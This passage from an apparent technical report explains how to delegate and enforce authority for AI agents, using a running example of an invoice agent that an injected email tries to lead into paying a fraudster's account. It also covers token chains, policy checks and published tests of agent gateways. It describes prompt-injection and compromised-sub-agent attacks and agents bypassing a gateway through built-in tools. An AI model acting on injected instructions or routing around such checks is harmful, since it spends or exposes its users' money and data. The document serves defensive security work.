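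An impersonation token is still safer than a password, because the authorization server can limit it to certain actions, a few minutes or a single use. But the log will show the agent's actions as Nia's. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram criticises a cruder version in which the agent reuses its user's login session. This has the same drawbacks as sharing a password.

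Some companies instead give the agent a service account, which is meant for software. This separates the agent from Nia, but Kalyanasundaram, of the identity-software company WSO2, points out that such accounts often have no owner, no expiry date and no link to anyone responsible. With delegation, the log can show both the agent and the person it acted for.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token Exchange is an OAuth standard for trading one token for another at the authorization server. Suppose Nia has logged in and has her own token.

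1. The invoice agent sends the authorization server two tokens: Nia's, as the *subject token*, and its own, as the *actor token*. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Nia. Nia's token can include a field called "may_act" that names the agent as someone who may.
3. If the server agrees, it issues a new token that names both of them.
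4. The agent presents the new token to the payment service.

If the agent sends only Nia's token, the result can only be impersonation, because the server has no second identity to record. With both, the main fields of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "nia",
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The subject is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act", short for actor, identifies who is using it. In the agent's earlier token, the subject was the agent itself.

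Now suppose the invoice agent leaves the reading of invoices to a sub-agent, the invoice reader. It shouldn't pass on the token above, because the reader could then submit payments. It gives the reader a token that covers only reading, and the reader exchanges that for one to use at the invoice folder:

```
{
  "aud": "invoice-folder",
  "sub": "nia",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-reader",
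    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor. An investigator who reads the chain from the inside out can see that the invoice agent was acting for Nia and brought in the reader.

Under the standard, a service such as the invoice folder may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding on a request. The earlier actors in the chain are there for information. If Nia and the reader can both open the payroll folder but the invoice agent can't, listing the invoice agent in the chain won't stop the reader from opening it. The authorization server has to prevent this when it issues the token. The standard allows the server to narrow the scope at each exchange but doesn't require it to.

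If the server cancels Nia's token, the tokens that the agents got from it may keep working until they expire, because an exchange does not by itself tie the new token to the old one. A company can build a system that cancels the agents' tokens too, but the standard does not provide one.

Support for "act" is also uneven. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an early proposal, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the actor across token types. A service that ignores the field would treat the agent's request as Nia's own, so the delegation would amount to impersonation.

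### The overlap rule

An agent acting for someone should be able to do only what the person, the agent and the resource all allow. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may take and *R* the set the resource permits, the agent's effective permission is the part they have in common:

effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ R

Suppose the finance manager starts using the invoice agent too, and the company widens the agent's permissions to suit both users.

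```
Nia (U)      = {read invoices, delete invoices, read suppliers, pay}
Agent (A)    = {read invoices, delete invoices, read suppliers,
                edit suppliers, pay}
Systems (R)  = {read invoices, read suppliers, edit suppliers, pay}

U ∩ A ∩ R    = {read invoices, read suppliers, pay}
A ∩ R        = {read invoices, read suppliers, edit suppliers, pay}
```

Nia and the agent may both delete invoices, but the overlap excludes deletion because the invoice folder keeps every invoice for the auditors. It also excludes editing suppliers, because Nia may not edit them. For spending, the lowest limit applies, so the finance manager can't pay more than €5,000 through an agent with a €5,000 limit.

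The last line shows what happens if the system doesn't check Nia's permissions. She can edit supplier records through the agent, and so can anyone who misleads the agent while it is working for her. An email with new bank details could lead the agent to change the account on file, and a later check that the payment goes to the account on file would still pass.

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) demonstrates this failure with salary data. Okta set up an MCP server with separate scopes for reading one's own salary, reading everyone's, and changing salaries. It then registered the same agent both as an ordinary application that used Token Exchange and as an agent with its own identity. The agent asked for different scopes on behalf of three users.

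| User and what the agent asked for | Is the user allowed? | Ordinary application | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, an engineer: own salary | Yes | Granted | Granted |
| Charlie: everyone's salary as well | No | Granted | Refused |
| Charlie: everyone's salary, and changing salaries | No | Granted | Refused |
| Alice, who plans pay: everyone's salary | Yes | Granted | Granted |
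| Alice: changing salaries as well | No | Granted | Refused |

Bob, in the chief financial officer's office, was allowed all three scopes and got them both ways.

The tokens that gave Charlie's agent too much access still had Charlie as their subject, but this had no effect on which scopes the server granted. A company that checks its logs for a user's name could therefore conclude that delegation was working even though the agent had far more access than the user.

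In the version that worked, the server refused the whole request if any part of it exceeded the permitted access. Applied strictly, the formula would have granted Charlie's agent access to Charlie's own salary and denied the rest. Refusing everything is less convenient but makes an excessive request easier to notice.

Okta sells the second setup and helped design the protocol behind it, so it had a reason to choose a weak alternative for comparison. The difference between the setups was whether the server checked the request against the user's permissions. Token Exchange didn't cause the failure, since the protocol in Okta's preferred setup also uses it and the authorization server can refuse an exchange under its own policy. The test is good evidence that a company can omit this check by accident, but it doesn't show that everyone who registers an agent as an application does so.

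The overlap is also only an upper limit on what Nia can hand over. It includes every payment up to €5,000, so she needs a narrower token to hand over only this week's approved invoices.

### Tokens that only get narrower

*Attenuation* means narrowing authority each time someone passes it on. With Token Exchange, the agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. Two other designs, *macaroons* and *Biscuit*, let whoever has the token narrow it without contacting a server.

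Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a list of limits followed by a code that proves nobody has removed any of them. The code comes from a keyed hash, a function that combines a key and a piece of text into a short string. Anyone with the key and the text can compute the string, but it is infeasible to recover the key from the string.

Call the function *H*, and let *K* be a secret key that only the payment service has. The service issues a token with the code s₀, and each later limit produces a new code from the previous one:

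```
s₀ = H(K,  "submit payments of up to €5,000")
s₁ = H(s₀, "only invoices 311, 312 and 315, as approved")
s₂ = H(s₁, "only until 10:00")
```

Whoever receives the token gets all three lines of text but only the last code, s₂. To add a fourth limit, they compute H(s₂, "the new limit") and replace s₂ with the result. This doesn't require *K*, so an agent can do it by itself.

To remove the 10:00 limit, they would need s₁, and they can't get it from s₂ because *H* can't be reversed. They can't edit the text either. When the payment service gets the token back, it recomputes every code in order, starting from *K*, and rejects the token if the last one doesn't match. It then checks that the request satisfies every limit. An agent could add a line that permits payments of up to €1 million, but the €5,000 limit would still apply.

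In Nia's company, the payment right could narrow like this. Invoice 311 is for €4,800, and the other two are for €1,250 and €600.

| Who narrows the token | Limit added | What the token can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | – | Any number of payments of up to €5,000, to any account |
| The company's accounting software | Only invoices 311, 312 and 315, for the approved amounts and to the accounts on file | Three payments, €6,650 in total |
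| The invoice agent, before passing it to a sub-agent | Only invoice 312 | One payment of €1,250 |

The second token would have stopped the payment to the account in the email, but only if the accounting software added the limit before the agent got the token. Attenuation limits only whoever receives the narrower token, so an agent that narrowed the first version itself would still have the original code and could go back to it after reading the email.

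The payment service also has to interpret the limit "invoice 311, as approved" and reject any token with a limit it can't interpret. It has to record which invoices it has paid, because the token doesn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice.

Only a service that knows *K* can check a macaroon, and anyone who knows *K* can also create one. Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of limits, and each holder who adds a block signs it with a key that came with the token. Any service can then check the whole token with the issuer's public key, but can't use that key to create new tokens.

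In Dantuluri and Sundi's comparison of standards, only macaroons and Biscuit fully provided attenuation. Neither fully protects against theft. A basic macaroon, for example, is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it.

### Newer standards

Several OAuth projects let systems pass on more detail about a delegation or pass the delegation further. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) lists the need for people and their agents to use other organisations' services as one of the main themes of current work. DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software.

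| Standard | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Details such as the amount and account number in the token | Finished |
| Identity Chaining | A way to carry a delegation from one organisation to another | Approved by the IETF's steering group in summer 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | A fixed record of the original request for every internal service that handles it | Draft of July 2026 |
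| Identity Assertion grant | A way for the company's login service to arrange an agent's access to other applications | Draft of May 2026 |

Rich Authorization Requests have been a finished standard for some time, but not all software makers have adopted them. Duende was still considering support in August 2026. DeCock describes an early proposal that builds on them, in which a bank could refuse an agent's $5,000 transfer and return a signed description of exactly what needs approval. The agent passes on the description but can't change it without invalidating the signature, so the person approving sees the same transfer request the bank received.

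Once a payment request enters a company's systems, it may pass through a dozen internal programs, and an attacker who controls one of them could change the amount or the payee. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token, valid for minutes at most, that can contain the user's identity and the details of the original request. Later programs can check that nobody has altered them. Like signing the body of a request, the token would not have stopped the €4,800 payment. The OAuth working group has agreed on the draft and planned to send it to the steering group in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version for agents, which is at a much earlier stage.

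The Identity Assertion grant, also known as Cross-App Access, is the protocol behind Okta's preferred setup. Normally, a user has to approve an agent's access to another application on that application's login page, and the employer may never find out. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) instead has the company's login service issue a signed statement that the agent can exchange for a token at the other application. The application still decides whether to accept the statement and which scopes to grant.

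This protocol is already in use, although the standard isn't finished. In June, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that an MCP extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension relies on this grant. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* describes support in Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, and argues that one advantage is fewer approval prompts for users to click through blindly.

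That is a good reason to let the employer decide, but it means Nia no longer approves the connection herself. A token with her name in it may record only that her employer allows agents to use that application for its accounts staff. InfoQ also notes that the extension controls whether a user can connect to a server and with what scope, but doesn't check individual actions after that.

### Testing a compromised sub-agent

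Dantuluri and Sundi measured how far delegation can limit the damage when an attacker takes over an agent. They assumed the attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes their test only if the agent still can't exceed the authority delegated to it.

They first built a system without such limits. It gave the main agent one broad bearer token, passed the same token to every sub-agent and tool, and let the model decide which actions were allowed. They then tried four attacks:

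- misleading an agent into misusing its authority
- replaying a stolen token
- using prompt injection to get permissions the task didn't need
- taking over a sub-agent that had too much access.

All four succeeded, as expected in a system with no other checks. The result matters only if real agent software works the same way, so the researchers also examined three popular frameworks for building agents and MCP's authorization rules.

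| Software | How they examined it | Which of their eight requirements it met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Short-lived tokens fully, several others partly |

MCP did better because it uses OAuth and ties each token to a particular server, but it has no rule that authority must narrow when one agent delegates to another. The assessment of MCP is less certain than the others because it receives partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for audit records in one of the paper's tables, and the reverse in another.

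None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own controls. The finding is that the frameworks set no limits if developers add none. An audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, provides some independent support because it reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

Their remedy is a *broker*, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools.

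1. Each agent proves its identity with a workload credential.
2. The broker turns a person's grant into a token.
3. When an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting the model and records the chain of delegation.
5. If someone revokes a token, the broker also rejects the tokens that came from it.

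The broker blocked all four attacks. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit from a token or delegating a token that belonged to another agent.

The researchers then generated 2,000 random delegations in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, each a tool paired with a resource. When the agents shared a bearer token, a compromised sub-agent could always take all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could take only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

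That is a 5,400-fold reduction, but the factor depends on the size of the simulated company. With 16,200 possible actions and the same tasks, it would have been 10,800, although the broker would have been no better. Dantuluri and Sundi say the size of the reduction isn't the main result. The broker matters because it makes the actions a sub-agent can take depend on its task rather than on how much the company has connected to its agents.

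The figure of 1.5 also follows almost directly from the design. The broker allows the delegated actions and refuses everything else, so the experiment mostly confirms that the code works. It doesn't show how few actions a real company would delegate, since somebody there has to decide what each sub-agent needs. If the company allowed each sub-agent 500 actions to avoid complaints, a compromised sub-agent could take all 500.

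Counting actions also doesn't measure how much harm a single action can do. If the tool is "submit payment" and the resource is the payment service, paying the account on file and paying the account in the email count as the same action. So a compromised sub-agent with a reach of one could still send €4,800 to a stranger.

The tests used scripted agents rather than live models. The researchers had not yet built the broker into any of the frameworks, and they have not released its code, so others can't easily repeat the tests. Their employer, VotalAI, sells a product based on the same principles. The broker's speed may be the most useful practical result. It needed about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop, far less than a model takes to write a request, so performance is a poor reason to leave out such a check. Defining narrow tasks will probably be the larger burden.

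### When many people share one agent

The overlap rule assumes that the agent is working for one person. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues for a different approach when an agent serves a whole team. Claude Tag, released in June 2026, puts Anthropic's model Claude in channels on the workplace messaging service Slack, where anyone in the channel can give it work.

In a direct message, Claude uses the accounts of the person it is talking to. In a shared channel, it has its own accounts, such as a GitHub identity for proposing code changes, and an administrator decides what each channel's Claude can reach. The model never receives the keys to these accounts. Anthropic explains that a separate program adds the keys to outgoing requests that match the administrator's rules.

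Anthropic gives two reasons for not having Claude act as a user in these channels. Agents increasingly work on their own, sometimes long after the person who asked has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager are fixing a bug together, it isn't clear whose permissions should apply.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a person can delegate authority in advance. Token Exchange lets the authorization server issue a renewable token for work that continues while the user is away. On Monday, Nia could authorize an agent to pay three named invoices on Friday. The second reason is harder to answer.

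```
Engineer          = {code, error logs}
Product manager   = {error logs, sales data}

What both may see   = {error logs}
What either may see = {code, error logs, sales data}
```

If Claude can use only what everyone in the channel may see, nobody gains access, but Claude can't read the code that the engineers want help with. Letting it use whatever any one member may see would give everybody access to something new. An administrator might settle on the code and the error logs, and the product manager could then ask Claude to read code that they can't open themselves. Anthropic calls this consequence unusual but necessary for this kind of agent.

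This differs from the failure in Okta's salary test, where nobody had decided that Charlie should see everyone's salary. Here, an administrator has decided that people in the channel may see the code through Claude. If the administrator was entitled to decide that, the product manager has permission to see it.

But the administrator's decision also covers people who join later. The security company Tenable, which works with Anthropic, examined this in *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026). Anyone can join a public channel in most Slack workspaces, so joining one may be enough to use whatever access Claude has there. Someone who adds a colleague to a private channel also lets that colleague direct Claude, perhaps without realising that they are granting access. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring people to log in and restricting who may direct Claude.

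Tenable also found that Claude's accounts are not always fully separate from people's. For services such as Google Drive, Claude uses the credential of the administrator who made the connection. Anthropic's post says that no personal credentials are used in shared channels, which seems inconsistent with Tenable's finding unless the administrator connects an account created for the purpose.

Curity, which sells a competing approach, replies to Anthropic in *AI Agent Access Control*. It agrees that an agent needs its own identity but objects that Claude's accounts stay valid between tasks, so there is always some access to steal or misuse. Keeping the keys away from the model makes theft harder but doesn't prevent misuse, because a misled Claude can still send requests that match the rules.

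Curity's more important objection is that the connected systems receive only Claude's identity, not the requester's, so they can't apply a rule that depends on who asked. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, similarly argues that the agent's identity shows who acted but not who authorized the action. Claude Tag's records can later help establish who authorized it, but a database that receives the request can't use them to refuse it.

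Anthropic has said it plans to add checks on the user, so that Claude acts only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allow it. That would restore the overlap rule for companies that want it. Anthropic also plans to let users approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. *Claude Tag*, a page on a personal website, describes a later feature that lets Claude use the requester's own connected accounts for that person's request in a channel. Teammates can't use those accounts, but the feature brings personal credentials into shared channels, which Anthropic had originally avoided.

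Tenable recommends per-user delegation wherever the work allows it, and Nia's company could follow this for payments. Suppose the company put the invoice agent in a channel with Nia, the finance manager and an intern who may read invoices but not pay them. The agent could use its own standing access to answer questions about invoices, since everyone there may read them. But if it also had standing access to the payment service, the intern could have it pay an invoice. The agent should therefore need a token from someone allowed to make payments before it makes one.

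## How can each action be checked when it is attempted?

Limiting the invoice agent to a few payments has no effect unless something compares each payment with the limit. An *enforcement point* is the component that every request must pass through and that allows or blocks it. It can stop the €4,800 payment if it checks the account number against the company's own records, but it can apply only rules that someone has written.

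### One payment, step by step

Suppose Nia's company puts an enforcement point between the invoice agent and the payment service.

1. The model writes a request to submit a payment, with an invoice number, an amount and an account number. No money has moved yet.
2. The program around the model sends the request to the enforcement point instead of the payment service.
3. The enforcement point identifies the principals. It authenticates the agent and establishes from the token that the agent is acting for Nia.
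4. A separate component, the *decision point*, applies the company's policy and looks up any facts it needs.
5. If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point forwards exactly the request it checked. Otherwise, it returns an error with a reason, which the agent can pass on to Nia.
6. The enforcement point records the request, the principals, the decision and the reason.

The decision point can run on another machine and serve many enforcement points, so the company doesn't have to rewrite its policy for every tool. NIST mentions AuthZEN, a specification that standardizes how the two components communicate.

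Sometimes the decision point doesn't respond or has no rule for the request. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes blocking the request in both cases, which engineers call *failing closed*. This will stop some legitimate work, but if an outage let every payment through, attackers would have a reason to cause one.

The log is good evidence only if nobody can change it without being detected. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that puts a fingerprint of the previous entry into each new one, so an edited entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the fingerprints, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest one where that person can't reach it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a system that separately records what the model requested, what the check allowed, what ran and what the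 receiving system got. An investigator can use these records to tell whether a payment was blocked or completed.

### Why the check sits outside the model

If the company instead asked the model to check its own payments against the company's rules, the email that influences which account the model pays could also influence how it applies those rules. A program that compares two account numbers gives the same result regardless of the email's content.

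A company that relies on the model to refuse dangerous actions also changes its protection whenever it changes models. Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, ran each scenario five times, and counted a scenario as a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action in any run. Among the 14 models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack, but Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused half.

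An outside check works only if the agent can't go around it. Kodathala also tried the gateway with two agent programs that still had built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after allowing it. If only the gateway has the credential for the payment service, the agent can't pay anyone by another route.

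The check can run in several places. Surapani and colleagues compare six, which would have different information about Nia's payment.

| Where the check runs | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool, amount and account | Requests that take another route |
| In the program that runs the agent | The task and the earlier steps | Anything outside that program |
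| In a wrapper around the payment tool | The exact amount and account | Hidden effects of the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the service | The token and the operation | What Nia asked for |
| In the operating system | Files and network connections | Whether anyone approved the payment |
| In the payment service | The final request | Everyone except the credential's holder |

Moving a check from the model toward the payment makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several checks. Nia's company could keep the €5,000 limit in the payment service, where no request can avoid it, and compare invoices and accounts at a gateway that can read the company's records.

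### The invoice rule

The payment service's original policy checked only that the agent could submit payments and that the amount was within the limit. A fuller rule also checks the task, the invoice and the account.

```
decide(agent, user, payment):

  task = task_register.find(payment.task_id)
  if task is missing or closed:            deny "task not open"
  if user did not give task to agent:      deny "not this agent's task"

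  invoice = approved_invoices.find(payment.invoice_id)
  if invoice is missing or already paid:   deny "no invoice to pay"
  if payment.amount ≠ invoice.amount:      deny "wrong amount"
  if payment.amount > €5,000:              deny "over the limit"

  supplier = supplier_records.find(invoice.supplier_id)
  if payment.account ≠ supplier.account:   deny "account not on file"

  allow
```

The €4,800 payment, for invoice 311, passes every check except the last.

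| Check | In the agent's request | In the company's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | This week's invoices | Open, given by Nia to the invoice agent | Pass |
| Invoice | 311 | Approved and unpaid | Pass |
| Amount | €4,800 | €4,800 | Pass |
| Limit | €4,800 | €5,000 | Pass |
| Account | The one in the email | The one on file | **Deny** |

The rule can block the payment without detecting fraud or prompt injection. Even if the supplier really had changed banks, the rule would block the payment until the finance manager updated the supplier's record. That delay is a real drawback for the supplier, but the agent has no permission to use the new account before the update.

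The facts the rule checks must come from records the agent can't change. The rule finds the supplier through the approved invoice, then the account through the supplier. If it instead relied on an "account verified" field in the request, the agent could fill in that field after reading the email.

The rule also depends on someone thinking to include the last check. Without it, the other checks would still pass and the money would go to the new account. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, acknowledges that an enforcement system can't apply a requirement missing from its policy.

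### Roles, attributes and relationships

Policy designers commonly use three kinds of rules. Role-based rules give permissions to everyone with a certain job. Attribute-based rules compare facts about the requester, the action, its target and the circumstances. Relationship-based rules depend on links, such as who owns a file or who assigned a task.

| Kind of rule | Example | Payment to the account in the email | Payment of invoice 311 to another supplier's account |
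|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Accounts clerks and their agents may submit payments | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attribute | The amount is at most €5,000 and the account is on the list of known accounts | Blocked | Allowed |
| Relationship | The account belongs to the supplier that sent the invoice | Blocked | Blocked |

Roles are easy to manage but too coarse to control individual payments. The attribute rule in the table blocks payments to unknown accounts, but it can't stop the agent from paying the wrong supplier. A more detailed rule could, if another system first looked up the right account and supplied it as an attribute of the invoice.

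Surapani and colleagues warn that attribute-based rules are only as reliable as the facts they use. If the system can't supply trustworthy information about a task's purpose, the rule must either block too much or rely on a description from the model it is meant to control. Relationship-based rules can't express whether a series of steps stays within an approved purpose. The invoice rule uses all three kinds. The role determines who can submit payments at all, attributes cover the amount and the state of the task, and relationships connect Nia, the agent, the invoice and the account.

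### Three designs and their tests

Kodathala's gateway and Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport check requests against rules that people write in advance. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task. The researchers all tested their own designs. Kodathala and the Progent team both used AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with attacks planted in the data the agent reads.

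| | aiAuthZ | Open Agent Passport | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Its sole author | The founder of the company that develops it | Its developers, at three universities |
| Test | AgentDojo banking tasks, two models | Public contest to trick a banking agent | AgentDojo, all four task areas |
| Successful attacks in the comparison condition | 0% | 74.6%, under a loose policy | 39.9% |
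| Successful attacks with the design | 0% | 0%, under a strict policy | 1.0% |
| Effect on legitimate work | Tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80% | Not tested | Little change |

In aiAuthZ, every user signs their messages with a secret key, so the gateway can identify who gave the latest instruction. It then checks that person's role, the details of the request and how often the agent has used the tool. Across eight attack scenarios and 15 models, no dangerous request reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows directly from the setup, because the attacker was not the agent's owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners.

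The signatures matter most when the attacker and the user are different people. Kodathala rebuilt nine incidents from an earlier study of misbehaving agents, and the full design blocked all nine. A version without signatures blocked only four, because it couldn't distinguish an owner's command from the same command sent by an impostor. Kodathala wrote that version to imitate Uchibeke's approach, so the result doesn't test Uchibeke's own software.

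In the banking test, the attacker's text reached the agent while it was working for its legitimate user, as the email did with Nia's agent. A signature can't prevent this kind of attack, and Kodathala credits a list of known payees with the protection instead. The gateway blocked seven requests that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. But no attack fully succeeded even without the gateway, so the test could measure the gateway's drawbacks better than its benefits.

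The score fell by 20 percentage points because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The test had so few tasks that a single payment could make this much difference, so 20% is a poor estimate of how much work a company would lose. A company with a steady set of suppliers would probably lose less, and one that often pays new people could lose more.

An **Open Agent Passport** is a signed list of what an agent may do and the limits it must stay within. The program running the agent must get a decision on each tool call before carrying it out. In a contest, people tried to talk a banking agent into transferring money.

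Under the loose policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. The policy blocked only five requests, and nearly all the other failures came from the model declining to request a transfer. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

The strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so a genuine customer couldn't have made a transfer either. The contest is still useful evidence that persuading the model did not get anyone past the check, but it doesn't show that a policy allowing genuine transfers would have stopped the same people. Results from the contest's three intermediate levels would be more informative, but the published comparison leaves them out. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed in skill or persistence.

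**Progent.** A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what details. It does this before the agent has read anything from outside. Its rules can then change as the agent learns more, but a separate program compares the old and new versions. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

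A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows anything the old one didn't. The check that compares the two policies doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't use persuasive wording to get a wider policy classified as narrower.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second set of tests, the Agent Security Bench, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. These results assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from deciding what the task needed before the agent read any hostile text.

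When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address, so this result shows what an ideal reviewer could achieve. They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within what the task requires. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 was better at resisting attacks by itself, and Progent lowered its attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

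Progent's guarantee depends heavily on the initial policy. Suppose the language model's first rule for Nia's task allows payments only to the account on file. The email might lead the model to propose adding the new account, but that would expand the policy and need approval. Now suppose the first rule allows payments to any account, because the model doesn't yet know the number. After the agent reads the email, the model could propose allowing only the new account. This change would narrow the policy, so it would take effect automatically, and the agent could send the €4,800 to the wrong account.

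*ToolFence* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Its rules can require a detail such as an account number to come from a particular field in the result of a particular tool. The initial rule could then require the account number to come from the supplier's record, even before anyone has looked it up. An account number from an email would fail the check.

Like Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, these checks add little delay. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, in tests where the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond. Uchibeke's online service typically took 53 milliseconds.

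### Proving that a request fits the policy

The zero-knowledge proofs that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose could let one organisation check another's authorization decisions. For example, a bank could verify that a payment matches an approved invoice without receiving the invoice, and the proof would not work for a different payment. Their prototype took about 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 to verify one. It doesn't yet cover changing circumstances, such as whether the task is still open. Even a complete version would prove only that the request met the policy when the agent made the proof. Something else would have to ensure that the bank carried out the same request and that the facts hadn't changed since the proof was made. The proof adds little inside one company, where the enforcement point can read the invoice itself.

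### When permission ends before the token does

A token's expiry time is a guess about how long a task will take. McGuinness gives the example of a finance chief's research agent that collects confidential figures for a board presentation. The board approves the presentation at 2:00 pm, but the agent is still collecting figures at 2:05. The token is valid and the access rules still allow the request, but the reason for the access is gone.

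The "task still open" check in the invoice rule addresses this, as long as the task gets closed. For Nia's agent, the company can close the task automatically once the agent has paid the listed invoices. Research for a board meeting has no such clear end, and a boardroom vote doesn't automatically update any computer, so someone has to be responsible for recording that the work is over.

Kodathala's gateway uses a timer instead. Each tool call must refer to a recent signed message from the user, so the agent's authority ends some time after the last instruction. This would stop a forgotten agent from running all weekend, but it would also stop a payment Nia had scheduled on Monday for Friday. A timer also can't detect that a task has finished early.

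Closing the task stops payments immediately only if the enforcement point checks the task's status before every payment. If it checks only once a minute to save time, an agent making one payment every two seconds could make 30 more payments after Nia closes the task. With only the original limit of €5,000 per payment, those payments could total €150,000. The full invoice rule would greatly reduce the risk because each payment would still need an approved, unpaid invoice.

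Surapani and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to end everything that results from a task, including sub-agents' access, saved data and requests already in progress. A central check can refuse a sub-agent's next payment even if its token is still valid, but it can't recall a payment already sent or delete the research agent's copies of the figures.

### Permitted payments that add up

Twenty payments of €4,900 are each within the €5,000 limit but total €98,000. If the company set the limit so that the finance manager would review large payments, someone could avoid the review by splitting one payment into twenty. Uchibeke calls this *structuring*, the term for splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting threshold.

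The invoice rule makes this harder, because each payment needs its own approved invoice. It doesn't help if a supplier sends twenty invoices for €4,900 and a busy clerk approves them all. The company also needs a limit on the total:

```
if paid_this_week + in_progress + payment.amount > €25,000:
    deny "over the weekly total"
```

Five payments of €4,900 come to €24,500 and pass. A sixth would bring the total to €29,400, so the enforcement point blocks it.

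The published version of Uchibeke's design checks each request separately. Its sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000, but the rules can't enforce that cap because they have no access to a running total. Uchibeke says the draft of the next version adds totals over a moving period. A moving period is better than a fixed week, since a limit that resets at midnight on Sunday would allow €24,500 just before midnight and again just after.

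A limit on a running total is harder to enforce than a limit on a single payment. Suppose the company has paid €19,600 this week and two copies of the agent each request €4,900 at the same moment. If both checks read the old total, each calculates a new total of €24,500. Both payments go through, and the real total is €29,400. The enforcement point therefore has to reserve the money for one request before it checks the next.

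Payments can also fail, or time out with no confirmation of whether they worked. *Agenra* counts an attempt against the limit even if its outcome is unknown. This can block a legitimate payment later in the week, but otherwise the total might omit money that was actually spent. *ToolFence* also limits the number of calls, so a task with three invoices could allow exactly three payments.

Spending is easy to limit because amounts can be added up. But if an agent is allowed to read supplier records and send email, it can email the records to a stranger, and there is no similar total to limit. Some systems track where information came from and restrict where it can go. However, Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of access controls and found none that fully limits what an agent can do by combining information from permitted actions. Of their seven requirements, they considered this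 one the least satisfied.

### When to ask a person

A rule can check whether an account is on file, but not whether the supplier has really changed banks. To confirm the change, someone has to call the supplier on a number the company already has, not one from the email. The request should go to the finance manager, because Nia isn't authorized to accept a new account.

"Allow this payment?" is a poor question because it doesn't show the approver what has changed. Surapani and colleagues want the approver to see the exact action and its details, where the information came from, and options other than yes or no, such as editing the request. Here, the finance manager should see both account numbers and that the new one came from an email. The approval should then apply only to that payment. *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties the approval to a fingerprint of the complete request, so changing any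 detail invalidates the approval.

People review requests less carefully when they are asked too often. NIST warns that relying heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of *consent fatigue*, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to attacks in which someone with a stolen password sends repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. If the company's own agents already flood the finance manager with requests, an attacker can exploit that fatigue without having to cause it.

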